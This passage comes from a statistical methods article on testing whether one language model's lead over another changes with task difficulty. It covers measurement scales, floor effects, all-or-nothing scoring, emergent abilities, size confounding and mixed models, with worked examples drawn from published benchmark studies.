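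Sudden drops like this make the gap between two models rise and then fall as difficulty increases, whenever one model fails at a lower difficulty than the other. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found such drops across nine kinds of reasoning problem. Models did well at the two lowest levels of complexity and deteriorated sharply beyond a threshold that varied by task. On the simplest puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), standard models matched or beat reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The reasoning models led at medium complexity, and both kinds scored zero on the most complex puzzles. Models have improved greatly since 2025, which would move these thresholds, but the same pattern can still appear.

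A slope test can miss a lead that is largest at medium difficulty. Suppose one model leads by 0, 10, 20, 10 and 0 points at five equally spaced difficulty levels, with 1,000 items at each. The estimated slope is exactly zero, and the 95% interval for the change from the easiest to the hardest level is only about −3 to +3 points. Comparing the easiest and hardest levels directly also shows no change. A researcher could therefore report a precise null result even though the lead depends strongly on difficulty.

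A test of whether all five gaps are equal would catch this. It takes each gap's distance from the average gap, divides it by the gap's standard error, squares the result and adds up the five squares. If the true gaps were equal, the sum would average 4 and exceed 9.5 in only 5% of studies. Here, with *v* at 0.18, the sum is about 156. This test assumes nothing about the shape of the curve, but has less power than the slope test when the gap changes along a straight line. Adding the square of difficulty to the regression is a compromise that can detect a single rise and fall.

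Researchers should choose the test, the difficulty levels and any curve they plan to fit before they see the gaps between models. Data Colada suspects that many published interactions exist because researchers tried one split of their data after another until the p-value fell below 0.05. Researchers can split a graded difficulty variable at many points, which gives them many chances to do this.

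## How the measurement scale can create or remove an effect of difficulty

In the running example, the large model's lead grows from 8 percentage points on easy items to 10 on hard ones. Measured in log-odds, another common scale for comparing success rates, the same lead shrinks. The choice of scale can therefore reverse the apparent effect of difficulty on the lead.

### Percentage points and log-odds

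The odds of success are the probability of success, *p*, divided by the probability of failure, 1 − *p*. A model that gets 80% of items right has odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, or four right answers for every wrong one. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at a score of 50% and have no upper or lower limit.

| Items | Small model | Large model | Gap in points | Small model, log-odds | Large model, log-odds | Gap in log-odds |
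|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 88% | 8 | 1.39 | 1.99 | 0.61 |
| Hard | 30% | 40% | 10 | −0.85 | −0.41 | 0.44 |

The change in the gap is +2 percentage points but −0.16 in log-odds, calculated before rounding.

This happens because the curve that connects the two scales is steep in the middle and flat near 0% and 100%. Solving *x* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for *p* gives this curve, the logistic curve *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), whose slope is *p*(1 − *p*). Midway between the two easy scores, at 84%, the slope is 0.134, so a gap of 0.61 in log-odds amounts to about 8 percentage points. Midway between the two hard scores, at 35%, the slope is 0.228, so the smaller gap of 0.44 amounts to 10 points.

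If the large model's lead were 0.61 in log-odds everywhere, it would look like this in percentage points:

| Small model's score | Large model's score | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.6% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 44% | 14 |
| 50% | 64.7% | 14.7 |
| 80% | 88% | 8 |
| 98% | 98.9% | 0.9 |

The large model leads by 8 percentage points on the easy items and 10 on the hard items, so its lead grows with difficulty on this scale. In log-odds its lead shrinks, because it would need a 14-point lead on the hard items to match its lead on the easy ones.

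More data would not settle which is right. With 460 items, neither change is significant, and the 95% interval for the change in log-odds runs from −0.76 to +0.44. But if the true scores equalled the observed ones, a study with 7,000 items per level would probably show a significant increase in percentage points and a significant decrease in log-odds, and both results would be correct.

### Interactions that no change of scale can remove

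Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, described this problem in memory research. Suppose people's recall falls further between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. They may not be forgetting faster in that condition, because the experiment measures the probability of a correct answer, while the theory is about the quality of the stored information, and the relation between the two may be curved. Loftus drew four possible curves for the same results. Under two of them, information was lost faster in that condition, under one it was lost equally fast in both, and under one it was lost more slowly.

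An interaction is removable if some transformation that keeps all the scores in the same order makes the gaps equal. The interaction in the running example is removable, but a crossover interaction is not. Suppose the large model led by 88% to 80% on easy items, but the small model led by 40% to 30% on hard ones. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores would keep the large model ahead on easy items and behind on hard ones, so the gaps could not become equal.

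Loftus adds that sampling error can produce a crossover in the data when the true scores have none. A convincing crossover therefore needs good evidence both that one model leads on the easier tasks and that the other leads on the harder ones.

The claim that size helps only on easy tasks falls between these cases. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) call such interactions "borderline nonremovable" in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. A gap of exactly zero is zero on every scale, so the claim, if true, holds on all of them. But it requires evidence that the gap on hard tasks is zero, which a non-significant test can't provide. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 significant interactions from one psychology journal's 2008 volume. They found 42 of this borderline kind and only four clear crossovers, though they had to judge about half of the 66 by eye.

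With three models and three difficulty levels, an interaction can be impossible to remove even without a crossover. These scores come from an abstract example in Loftus's paper:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| B | 65% | 50% | 45% |
| C | 55% | 35% | 10% |

The models have the same ranking at every level, but no scale makes the gaps between them constant. Suppose one did, so that each score was the sum of a value for the model and a value for the level. Model A's medium score is higher than B's easy score, so A + medium > B + easy. Model B's hard score is higher than C's medium score, so B + hard > C + medium. Adding the inequalities and cancelling the shared terms gives A + hard > C + easy. But A's hard score is 50% and C's easy score is 55%, which contradicts this.

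### Which scale answers which question

The running example gives different answers on four scales that researchers commonly use.

| Scale | Large model's advantage on easy items | On hard items | Larger on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 8 | 10 | Hard items |
| Relative increase in right answers | 10% | 33% | Hard items |
| Relative reduction in errors | 40% | 14% | Easy items |
| Log-odds | 0.61 | 0.44 | Easy items |

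Percentage points suit questions about practical consequences. A company with 1,000 tasks of each kind would complete 80 more easy tasks and 100 more hard ones by switching to the large model. This calculation doesn't require a theory of ability. Someone who pays for correct answers cares about the probability of getting one, although Loftus argued that this probability is interesting only for what it reveals about a theoretical quantity.

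Relative error rates matter to someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. Switching to the large model lengthens the average interval between errors from 5 items to 8.3 on easy items, but only from 1.4 to 1.7 on hard items. The weakness of this scale is that it does not reflect how common the errors were to begin with. The 40% reduction on easy items prevents 8 errors per 100 items, while the 14% reduction on hard items prevents 10.

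Log-odds suit questions about underlying ability if ability and difficulty combine as they do in the Rasch model, which a later section covers. In that model, an AI model with ability *a* has log-odds of *a* − *d* of correctly answering an item of difficulty *d*. When two AI models answer the same item, *d* cancels, so the gap in log-odds is the difference between their abilities. The gap in percentage points still varies with difficulty, even though neither model's ability changes.

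In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) use this approach to ask whether language models can draw on local cultural knowledge more easily in the local language or in English. They tested about 80 models in 13 languages. For each model, they took the gap between the two languages on culture-specific questions and subtracted the gap on culturally neutral ones, which reflects general proficiency. The two sets of questions differ in difficulty, so they measured both gaps in log-odds, which makes the gaps comparable only if the Rasch model is roughly right. After the subtraction, the local language was ahead in 98% of the combinations of model and language, including many where English gave better results on the culture-specific questions. Much of this reversal comes from the subtraction itself, which could also be done in percentage points.

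It may not be. Log-odds also give great weight to differences near 0% and 100%, so an improvement from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as one from 50% to 91%.

Comparing the log-odds of two models' average scores on a task can also understate the gap between them on individual items. Suppose the small model has a 10% chance on half the items and a 90% chance on the rest, and the large model leads by 1.0 in log-odds on every item. Their average scores are 50% and 59.6%, a gap of only 0.39 in log-odds. A hard task whose items vary more in difficulty could therefore show a smaller gap than an easy task, even if the large model's lead on every item were the same in both.

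Paired results can avoid this problem by counting the items that only the large model got right (*b*) and those that only the small model got right (*c*). If the Rasch model holds and the two models' answers to an item are independent given its difficulty, ln(*b*/*c*) estimates the item-level gap. This gives ln(44/12) = 1.30 on the easy items and ln(10/4) = 0.92 on the hard ones. Both are about twice as large as the gaps from the average scores, but the large model's lead is still smaller on the hard items.

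A claim about difficulty should therefore name its scale, and researchers should choose the scale, like the test, before they see the results.

### Floors, ceilings and guessing

If the better of two models scores 3% on the hard items, the gap can be at most 3 points, however much the models differ in ability. Scores also vary little near 0%, so the standard error in percentage points is small, and a study may report a narrow confidence interval around zero for the gap. This is good evidence that neither model can solve many of those items, but it gives almost no information about how the models would compare on slightly easier ones. The gap and its standard error shrink in the same way near 100%. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn against including a condition that is too hard or too easy and then treating the missing gap there as an interaction.

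Converting scores to log-odds doesn't recover the information lost when scores are near 0%. A model with a true score of 2% gets all 60 hard items wrong about 30% of the time, and the log-odds of a 0% score are minus infinity. Analysts can keep the log-odds finite by adding half a right answer and half a wrong one, but for scores near 0% the estimate then depends heavily on that correction.

With four answer options, a model that knows nothing scores 25% on average by guessing at random. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses the rest, its expected score is 0.25 + 0.75*k*, so *k* = (score − 0.25)/0.75. Suppose all 460 items in the running example had four options.

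| Items | Small model knows | Large model knows | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.3% | 84% | 10.7 | 0.65 |
| Hard | 6.7% | 20% | 13.3 | 1.25 |

In percentage points, the correction multiplies both gaps by 4/3, so it can't change the direction of the effect. In log-odds, it moves the change in the gap from −0.16 to +0.61, so the large model's lead now grows with difficulty on both scales. The corrected log-odds figure is very uncertain, because the small model's hard score of 30% is less than one standard error above the guessing level. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only models that scored above 35% on every set of questions.

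### A benchmark where most models scored about the same at every level

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in ALEM, a simulated survival world. Three copies of a model work as a team to mine, build, trade and fight. Higher difficulty settings keep the layout of the world the same but make cooperation harder. More tasks need the whole team at once, agents have less time to finish what a teammate began, and agents fail more often at work outside their speciality. Scores are percentages of the maximum reward.

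| Team | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 language models | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Agents trained for a billion steps in ALEM | 21.4 | 19.9 | 15.3 |
| Scripted agents with full information | 31.1 | 28.3 | 11.4 |
| Three of the researchers | 26.6 | Not tested | 22.1 |

Tessera and colleagues conclude that most of the language models don't coordinate reliably enough for the difficulty setting to make much difference, which would explain why the first row appears to show no effect. Most models never got beyond the basic achievements at any setting. The other teams' results show that the setting does make the world harder, although the human evidence comes from only one session per level, with a longer time limit on the hard level.

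The floor also affects the gap between the trained agents and the language models. The trained agents lead the average language model by 15.3 points on easy tasks and 9.1 on hard ones. The lead shrinks because the trained agents' scores drop, while the language models already score so low on easy tasks that theirs can't drop much. The smaller lead is therefore poor evidence that the language models are better at handling difficulty.

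A floor doesn't explain all the results, though. The three strongest language models lost between 1 and 3 points from easy to hard, as expected if they had more room to fall. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose from 3.5 to 7.3, and the 95% intervals for those two scores don't overlap. The rise is too large to dismiss as chance, even allowing for the fact that it is the largest among 13 models. The average is flat partly because rises and falls cancel out.

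### All-or-nothing scoring

Many benchmarks give credit only if every part of an answer is right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never corrects an error, it gets all *t* steps right with probability *p*^*t*.

Suppose each hard item in the running example were a chain of five easy ones. The small model would score 0.8⁵ = 33% and the large one 0.88⁵ = 53%. The large model's lead would grow from 8 points to 20, even though each model's accuracy on a single step had not changed.

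If one model has a 98% success rate per step and the other 99%, the second model's percentage-point lead on the whole chain first grows as chains get longer, then shrinks.

| Steps | Weaker model | Stronger model | Lead in points | Lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 1 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 81.7% | 90.4% | 8.7 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 36.4% | 60.5% | 24.1 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 13.3% | 36.6% | 23.3 | 1.33 |
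| 300 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.7 | 3.09 |

As tasks get longer, one model's lead over the other rises and then falls in percentage points but keeps growing in log-odds. This interaction between model and length disappears when the success rate, *p*^*t*, is transformed to ln(−ln(*p*^*t*)), which equals ln(*t*) + ln(−ln(*p*)). The first term depends only on task length and the second only on the model, so the gap between the models is 0.70 at every length.

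*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula, ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), to calculate how many steps a model can complete with probability *s* if it completes each step with probability *p*. For a 50% chance of success, a model can complete about 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore look very large when measured by task length. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) similarly notes that the length of tasks AI models can complete can grow without limit, while the error rate it depends on only approaches zero.

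Real models depart from the formula in both directions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total. Most got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy per turn declined as the task went on, and declined further when they put errors into the record of earlier turns. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

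In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long sequences of dependent software operations, GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single segments. If errors were independent, it would succeed on 35% of 20-segment chains, but it succeeded on 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from more lenient grading of chains, which leaves out some of the earlier checks. *APIFlow-Bench* also suggests that success is correlated within a session, so a model that completes the early segments tends to complete the later ones. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), accordingly treats independent errors as a useful baseline and not an established law.

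### The dispute over sudden abilities

All-or-nothing scoring was central to a dispute about whether language models suddenly gain abilities as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric.

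"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) tested models from the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. The share of exactly correct answers rose abruptly with model size, but the number of wrong tokens (the small chunks of text that a model produces) in the same outputs fell smoothly. When tested on more items, the smaller models, which had seemed unable to do the tasks, sometimes got them right. A score of 0% on a small test may only mean that the true success rate is too low for the test to detect.

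Over 92% of the sudden abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of tests, appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those metrics. Rescoring the same outputs with a different metric gives stronger evidence, because only the metric changes. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that sudden abilities are impossible in language models.

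The 2022 paper had anticipated part of this objection by showing that the jumps on three tasks remained under metrics that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues replied with simulations in which a small change in the error rate caused a sharp change in two such metrics, BLEU and a version of ROUGE.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, gave a more serious reply. They followed models during training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy stayed at the guessing level of 25% until the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell to about 2.2. The probability that models gave to the correct option, a continuous metric, showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which measures errors in predicted probabilities, improved earlier, but until the threshold it was no better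 than if the models had given all four options equal probability. A smooth curve can therefore make it hard to see when a model starts to do better than guessing.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, describe how smooth and sudden change can both be real. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying only the random starting point, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many model sizes, the results formed one cluster of failures and one of successes, even under a continuous metric. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump. The evidence comes from small models and from larger ones that the researchers partly reset and retrained, so it may not describe the largest models. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*,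 concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them.

Researchers who compare models across difficulty levels can run the same check by scoring one set of outputs twice, once all-or-nothing and once with partial credit. If a gap between models disappears on hard items under all-or-nothing scoring but remains under partial credit, the models still differ in how much of each problem they solve. That difference matters when a partial solution is useful, as a half-correct proof may be to a mathematician, but not when the task has to be completed, as with a bank transfer.

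## When the models compared differ in size

In the running example, the gap on the easy items is highly significant, so the large model is almost certainly better than the small one on items of that kind. But size may not be the reason, because the two models may also differ in training data, tuning or age. Testing them on more items wouldn't help identify which of these differences matters. We have 460 items for comparing these two models, but a sample of only two models for any claim about size. The same limit applies when size means the number of agents in a network.

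### Five models and 150,000 answers

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on school mathematics problems in 15 languages. Each language had 100 problem templates, and each template had 20 versions with different names and numbers, so each model answered 30,000 items. Nearly all the models did better in English than in the other languages, so English can serve as the easy level here and the average of the other 14 languages as the hard one.

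With more than two models, the interaction becomes a slope that measures how the drop in score from easy to hard tasks changes with model size. Here are five models from five developers.

| Model | Parameters | English | Other languages | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.2 | 2 billion | 62.1% | 21.1% | 41.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 87.1% | 71.2% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 92.1% | 72.3% | 19.8 |
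| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 82.9% | 40.6% | 42.3 |
| EuroLLM | 22 billion | 63.0% | 50.1% | 12.9 |

Let *x* be the logarithm of the number of parameters to base 2, so that one unit of *x* is a doubling. The best-fitting line has a slope of −3.5, which means that the drop shrinks by 3.5 points per doubling. The standard error of the slope is

*s*/√(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)²),

where *s* is the typical distance of the models from the line. Here *s* is 15.4 points and the denominator is 2.73, which gives a standard error of 5.7 points.

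A 95% interval would normally extend 1.96 standard errors to either side, but that assumes *s* is well measured. Fitting a line to five models leaves only three degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter, so the multiplier rises to 3.18. The resulting interval runs from −21.5 to +14.5 points per doubling, which is compatible with a drop that vanishes quickly as models grow or one that gets much worse.

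An analyst who treated the 150,000 answers as independent would get a standard error of 0.4 and an interval from −4.3 to −2.7. That interval ignores the templates but is otherwise reasonable for the slope through these five models. It is far too narrow for a claim about model size in general. Adding more items would hardly make such a claim more precise. Enevoldsen and colleagues put the standard error of a score in one language at about 2.3 points, so the choice of items accounts for only about 3% of the variance around the line.

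The multiplier is 12.7 with three models, 4.3 with four and 2.3 with ten. With two models, the interval can't be calculated because a line fits two points exactly. If the scatter and the spread of sizes stayed as they are here, detecting a true slope of −3.5 with 80% power would take about 100 independent models.

### Size and what comes with it

The scatter is large because models of the same size can be very different. Among the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that Enevoldsen and colleagues ran without reasoning, average scores ranged from 26% to 86%. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters beat OLMo 2 with 32 billion. Release date matters too. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters scored slightly higher than the older Qwen2.5 with 14 billion.

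Other differences between the models can confound the slope. If the larger models in a sample also tend to be newer, or had better training data, the slope includes the effect of those advantages and overstates the effect of size. If the newest models are small, the slope understates it.

Comparing models within one family removes much, but not all, of the problem. The models usually share an architecture and have a similar mix of training data, but developers sometimes train the smaller ones on the outputs of larger ones.

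The drawback is that models in one family are not independent. A line through the seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, has a slope of −5.0 points per doubling in size, with an interval from −7.0 to −3.1. That looks much more precise than the result from five developers. But all seven models reflect the same choices about which languages to train on, and another family may behave differently. The published scores for the nine families show how much families differ.

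| Family | Smallest and largest model (billions of parameters) | Drop, smallest model | Drop, largest model | Change per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 and 27 | 38.6 | 5.8 | −6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 and 72 | 35.7 | 6.8 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 and 32 | 35.9 | 5.6 | −5.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8 and 27 | 36.5 | 4.4 | −6.3 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 and 32 | 44.2 | 32.7 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 | 42.8 | 23.2 | −8.9 |
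| Granite 3.2 | 2 and 8 | 41.0 | 41.1 | 0 |
| Apertus | 8 and 70 | −5.6 | −35.8 | −9.7 |
| EuroLLM | 9 and 22 | 7.9 | 12.9 | +3.9 |

Apertus is odd in that it did worse in English than in the other languages.

A simple way to account for the dependence is to treat each family as one observation. The nine changes average −4.4 points per doubling, with an interval from −7.7 to −1.0, so the drop seems to shrink with size. But three of the families are generations of Qwen and two are generations of OLMo. Averaging within each developer first leaves six observations, with a mean of −3.9 and an interval from −9.1 to +1.3. The result's significance therefore depends on whether successive generations from one developer count as independent, which is a matter of judgment.

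Enevoldsen and colleagues fitted a more elaborate log-odds regression to 46 model configurations from the nine families, counting a model run both with and without reasoning as two. The regression includes a term for each family's overall strength, so that it doesn't treat models from the same family as independent observations. These terms have a standard deviation of 1.31, and doubling a model's parameters adds about 0.95 to the log-odds. A model from a family one standard deviation above average therefore performs like a model 2.6 times its size from an average family.

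In their regression, the gap between languages with much and little text on the web narrows as model size increases (p < 0.001). Because large models have little room to improve in English, they also checked for a ceiling effect by keeping only models that scored below 90% in English. The estimate shrank from −0.27 to −0.19 but remained significant. However, the regression has no term that lets model families differ in how much size narrows the gap. The families appear to differ in the table, so the published standard error is probably too small.

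### The INCLUDE-2.0 regression

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, asked nearly the same question and did not find a clear effect. Their benchmark has more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, each with an English translation. For the analysis of size they kept only questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as mathematics and physics, and used 22 open models from six families. The regression is

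log-odds of a right answer = *β*₀ + *β*₁ log *P* + *β*₂*c* + *β*₃*c* log *P* + family, language and item effects.

*P* is the number of parameters. Romanou and colleagues subtract the average from log *P* so that zero means an average-sized model. The condition *c* is 1 when the question is in its original language and 0 when it is in English.

| Term | What it measures | Estimate and 95% interval |
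|---|---|---|
| *β*₀ | Log-odds of success in English for an average-sized model | 0.17 (−0.11 to 0.43) |
| *β*₁ | Improvement in English with size | 0.43 (0.14 to 0.73) |
| *β*₂ | Original language minus English, for an average-sized model | −0.37 (−0.62 to −0.14) |
| *β*₃ | Change in that difference with size | 0.08 (−0.21 to 0.45) |
| Family effects | Each family's overall strength and its own rate of improvement with size | Rates from 0.08 to 0.57 |
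| Language effect | How hard the questions from one language are in general | One value per language |
| Item effect | How hard one question is in both versions | One value per question |

A positive value of the interaction, *β*₃, means that the gap between English and the original language is smaller for larger models. The estimate is positive, but its interval includes zero, and Romanou and colleagues report "no reliable evidence" that the gap narrows. That wording is correct, and shortening it to "size has no effect on the gap" would be wrong.

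If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold increase in parameters adds 2.3 to log *P* and changes the gap by 0.18, with an interval from −0.49 to +1.03. The gap for an average-sized model is −0.37, so a tenfold increase could more than double the gap or turn it into an advantage for the original language.

This also means the two multilingual studies don't contradict each other. Converted to the same units, Enevoldsen and colleagues' estimate is a narrowing of about 0.2 for a language with one standard deviation less web text, which is well inside the INCLUDE-2.0 interval.

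The family terms matter most for *β*₁. Without them, the eight Qwen and six Gemma models would count as 14 independent pieces of evidence about size. The other four families have only two models each, so their individual rates of improvement are hard to estimate.

The printed equation has no term for the individual model, although a model can be much better or worse than its family and size would suggest, and no term that lets *β*₃ vary between families. With so many answers and neither term, the interval for *β*₃ should be very narrow, yet the published one is wide. This may be because Romanou and colleagues used an approximate fitting method, or because the regression they ran had more terms than the one they printed. A regression that let *β*₃ vary between families would show how well data from six families can answer the question.

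### Training the same model again

Training a model starts from random values and goes through the data in random order, so a second run of the same procedure produces a different model. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish claims about one trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it. To support claims about the procedure, they trained BERT-Base, then a widely used language model, 25 times.

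Sellam and colleagues proposed a method for computing the uncertainty. The analyst draws 25 training runs and a new set of test items, both at random with replacement, and calculates the average score of those runs on those items. Repeating this many times gives a spread of averages that includes error from both the training runs and the test items. When two models come from the same initial training run, the analyst can keep them together as a pair. Models of different sizes can't share a run, so Sellam and colleagues treat their training errors as uncorrelated.

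*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) uses repeated training to compare model sizes item by item. The team ran the main training 10 times for each of five sizes of BERT, then adapted each result to a task five times, which gave 50 models per size.

Comparing single models would have been misleading. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the largest model was worse than the second-largest on 4.5% of items and better on 7%. But two models of the second-largest size, differing only in the randomness of the adaptation, disagreed on about 8% of items, even though their overall accuracy differed by just 0.1 points.

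Zhong and colleagues calculated how often models of each size got each item right across their runs. On 4.2% of items, the largest models' success rate was at least 40 percentage points below that of the smallest. To estimate how many such items chance would produce, they mixed the runs into two groups, each with half the large and half the small models, and compared the groups. The success rates differed that much on only 0.35% of items. Subtracting this from 4.2% gives a lower bound of about 4% of items on which the largest models really are worse, although they are 10 percentage points better overall.

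The bound was 6% when Zhong and colleagues counted all 50 models of a size as independent, and 4% when they averaged the five adaptations of each main training run and counted 10. Some of the items had wrong or doubtful labels, but they judged 66% of the labels they examined on these MNLI items to be correct, compared with 86% on other items.

These results come from models that are tiny by current standards, and few developers could afford to train a large model ten times. The 2026 study of brevity constraints described at the start also found small models ahead on some problems (7.7%), but it compared different models rather than repeated runs of the same ones.

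For average scores, training randomness may matter less than the choice of model. In Zhong and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of overall accuracy across repeated runs was only 0.2 to 0.3 points, which is negligible beside the standard errors in the running example. But the test was large and resembled the training data. In the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the random starting point alone could determine whether a model succeeded or failed. A study that tests one model per size on its hardest level could therefore mistake the effect of the starting point for an effect of size.

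### Whether larger models fail less consistently

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) studied size and difficulty together, but looked at the kind of error instead of the score. A model can fail by giving the same wrong answer every time or by giving different answers on different attempts. The distinction matters for safety because a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal poses a different danger from an erratic one.

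They split error into squared bias, which is the consistent part, and variance. For an item scored right or wrong, let *x* be the model's probability of success. Its expected error is 1 − *x*, and

1 − *x* = (1 − *x*)² + *x*(1 − *x*),

where (1 − *x*)² is the squared bias and *x*(1 − *x*) the variance. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. They use this form for the unit tests in a coding benchmark. For multiple-choice questions their main measure is a version based on probabilities, and they report that other versions gave similar results.

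The main comparison of sizes used Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on 5,700 questions from the knowledge test MMLU. Each model answered every question 30 times, three times with each of 10 sets of example questions in the prompt. The team sorted the questions into equal-sized groups by the length of the largest model's reasoning, treating longer reasoning as a sign of a harder question.

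Accuracy rose with model size in every group, and rose fastest on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and rose on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the rise noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all groups, while variance fell much more slowly on harder questions. The results were broadly similar for the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest MMLU questions.

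A rise in error-incoherence can mean that a model has become more accurate rather than more erratic. For a single item with success rate *x*, the measure is *x*(1 − *x*) divided by 1 − *x*, which equals *x*. If a small model has a 10% chance of getting each hard item right and a large one has a 40% chance, error-incoherence rises from 10% to 40% because the large model is better. On easy questions, the measure can fall as models improve if the remaining errors are on a few items that the large model always gets wrong.

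The figures from Zhong and colleagues show the same pattern for variation between training runs instead of between answers. Variance on MNLI was 0.053 for their smallest model and 0.050 for their largest, but its share of the error rose from 21% to 31% because bias fell by much more.

Sampling 30 answers per question addresses the uncertainty that arises because a model's answers to the same question vary. Hägele and colleagues resampled 100 answers per question from another model, o3-mini, and found that averages over all the questions settled at around 30, which shows that they had enough answers to describe the models they tested. This check doesn't measure how much another model family would differ, or how much results vary between training runs, since they didn't retrain any of the language models. Qwen3 has six models of up to 32 billion parameters in the range they studied, so each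 trend line has at most six points, all from one family.

The larger problem is that the measure of difficulty, reasoning length, comes from the largest model in the comparison. The questions it reasons about at length are likely to include some that confuse this model in particular, and its answers to those would be unusually inconsistent. It is also likely to answer the same way each time when it reasons only briefly. Sorting questions by its reasoning length could therefore raise the largest model's error-incoherence in the hardest group and lower it in the easiest, which is the pattern the paper reports.

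Another of their experiments gives evidence for this concern. For each question in GPQA, a science test, they compared a model's longer attempts with its shorter ones. The longer attempts were much less consistent, although accuracy was about the same. Longer reasoning is therefore associated with inconsistency even when the question, and so its difficulty, stays fixed.

However, reasoning lengths were correlated across models of different sizes and families, and accuracy fell as reasoning length increased, so reasoning length does measure difficulty to some extent. The team also ran an experiment in which size was less confounded, training small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters on the same data to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. This suggests that size affects the kind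 of error, but every network worked on the same function, so the experiment can't show that the effect depends on task difficulty.

The Qwen3 result needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the Qwen3 models. Hägele and colleagues could regroup the same questions by the reasoning length or pass rate of a model from another family, without collecting any new Qwen3 answers. If error-incoherence still rose with size on the hardest questions and fell on the easiest, the original grouping would no longer be a likely explanation for the pattern.

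## Analysing many models and tasks together

With two models and two groups of items, there is only one change in the gap between models to test. A study with 20 models and dozens of tasks has thousands of such changes, many of them estimated from tasks with few items. A mixed model estimates the gaps together in a single regression. It treats some effects, usually those of the AI models and difficulty levels, as fixed quantities of interest, and others, usually those of the items, as random draws from a population.

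### A logistic mixed model, term by term

The simplest regression for the running example has only a model effect:

log-odds of a right answer = *μ* + *α* × *large*.

It pools all 460 items, so it compares overall scores of 73% and 82% and ignores difficulty. Adding *γ* × *hard* lets scores fall on hard items, but forces the large model's lead in log-odds to be the same at both levels. The product term *δ* × *large* × *hard* removes that restriction and carries the change in the gap. Finally, an item effect *bᵢ* lets item *i* be easier or harder than the average for its level:

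log-odds = *μ* + *α* × *large* + *γ* × *hard* + *δ* × *large* × *hard* + *bᵢ*.

| Term | Meaning | Approximate value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *μ* | Small model's log-odds on an average easy item | 3 |
| *α* | Large model's lead on easy items | 1.30 |
| *γ* | Change in the small model's log-odds from easy to hard | −5 |
| *δ* | Change in the gap from easy to hard | −0.38 |
| *bᵢ* | Item *i* compared with the average for its level | Standard deviation of 3 |

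The standard error of *δ* is about 0.68, so its 95% interval runs from −1.7 to +0.9 and the p-value is 0.57. As with the simpler tests, the data are compatible with a lead that shrinks, grows or stays the same.

These coefficients describe single items, so they can't be converted directly into scores. Log-odds of 3 mean a 95% chance of success on an average easy item, but the small model's score on the easy items is 80%, because some of them are much harder than average. To get a score from the fitted model, the analyst has to average the predicted probabilities over all the items.

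Each assumption in the regression buys something, at a price if it is wrong.

| Assumption | What it buys | If it is false |
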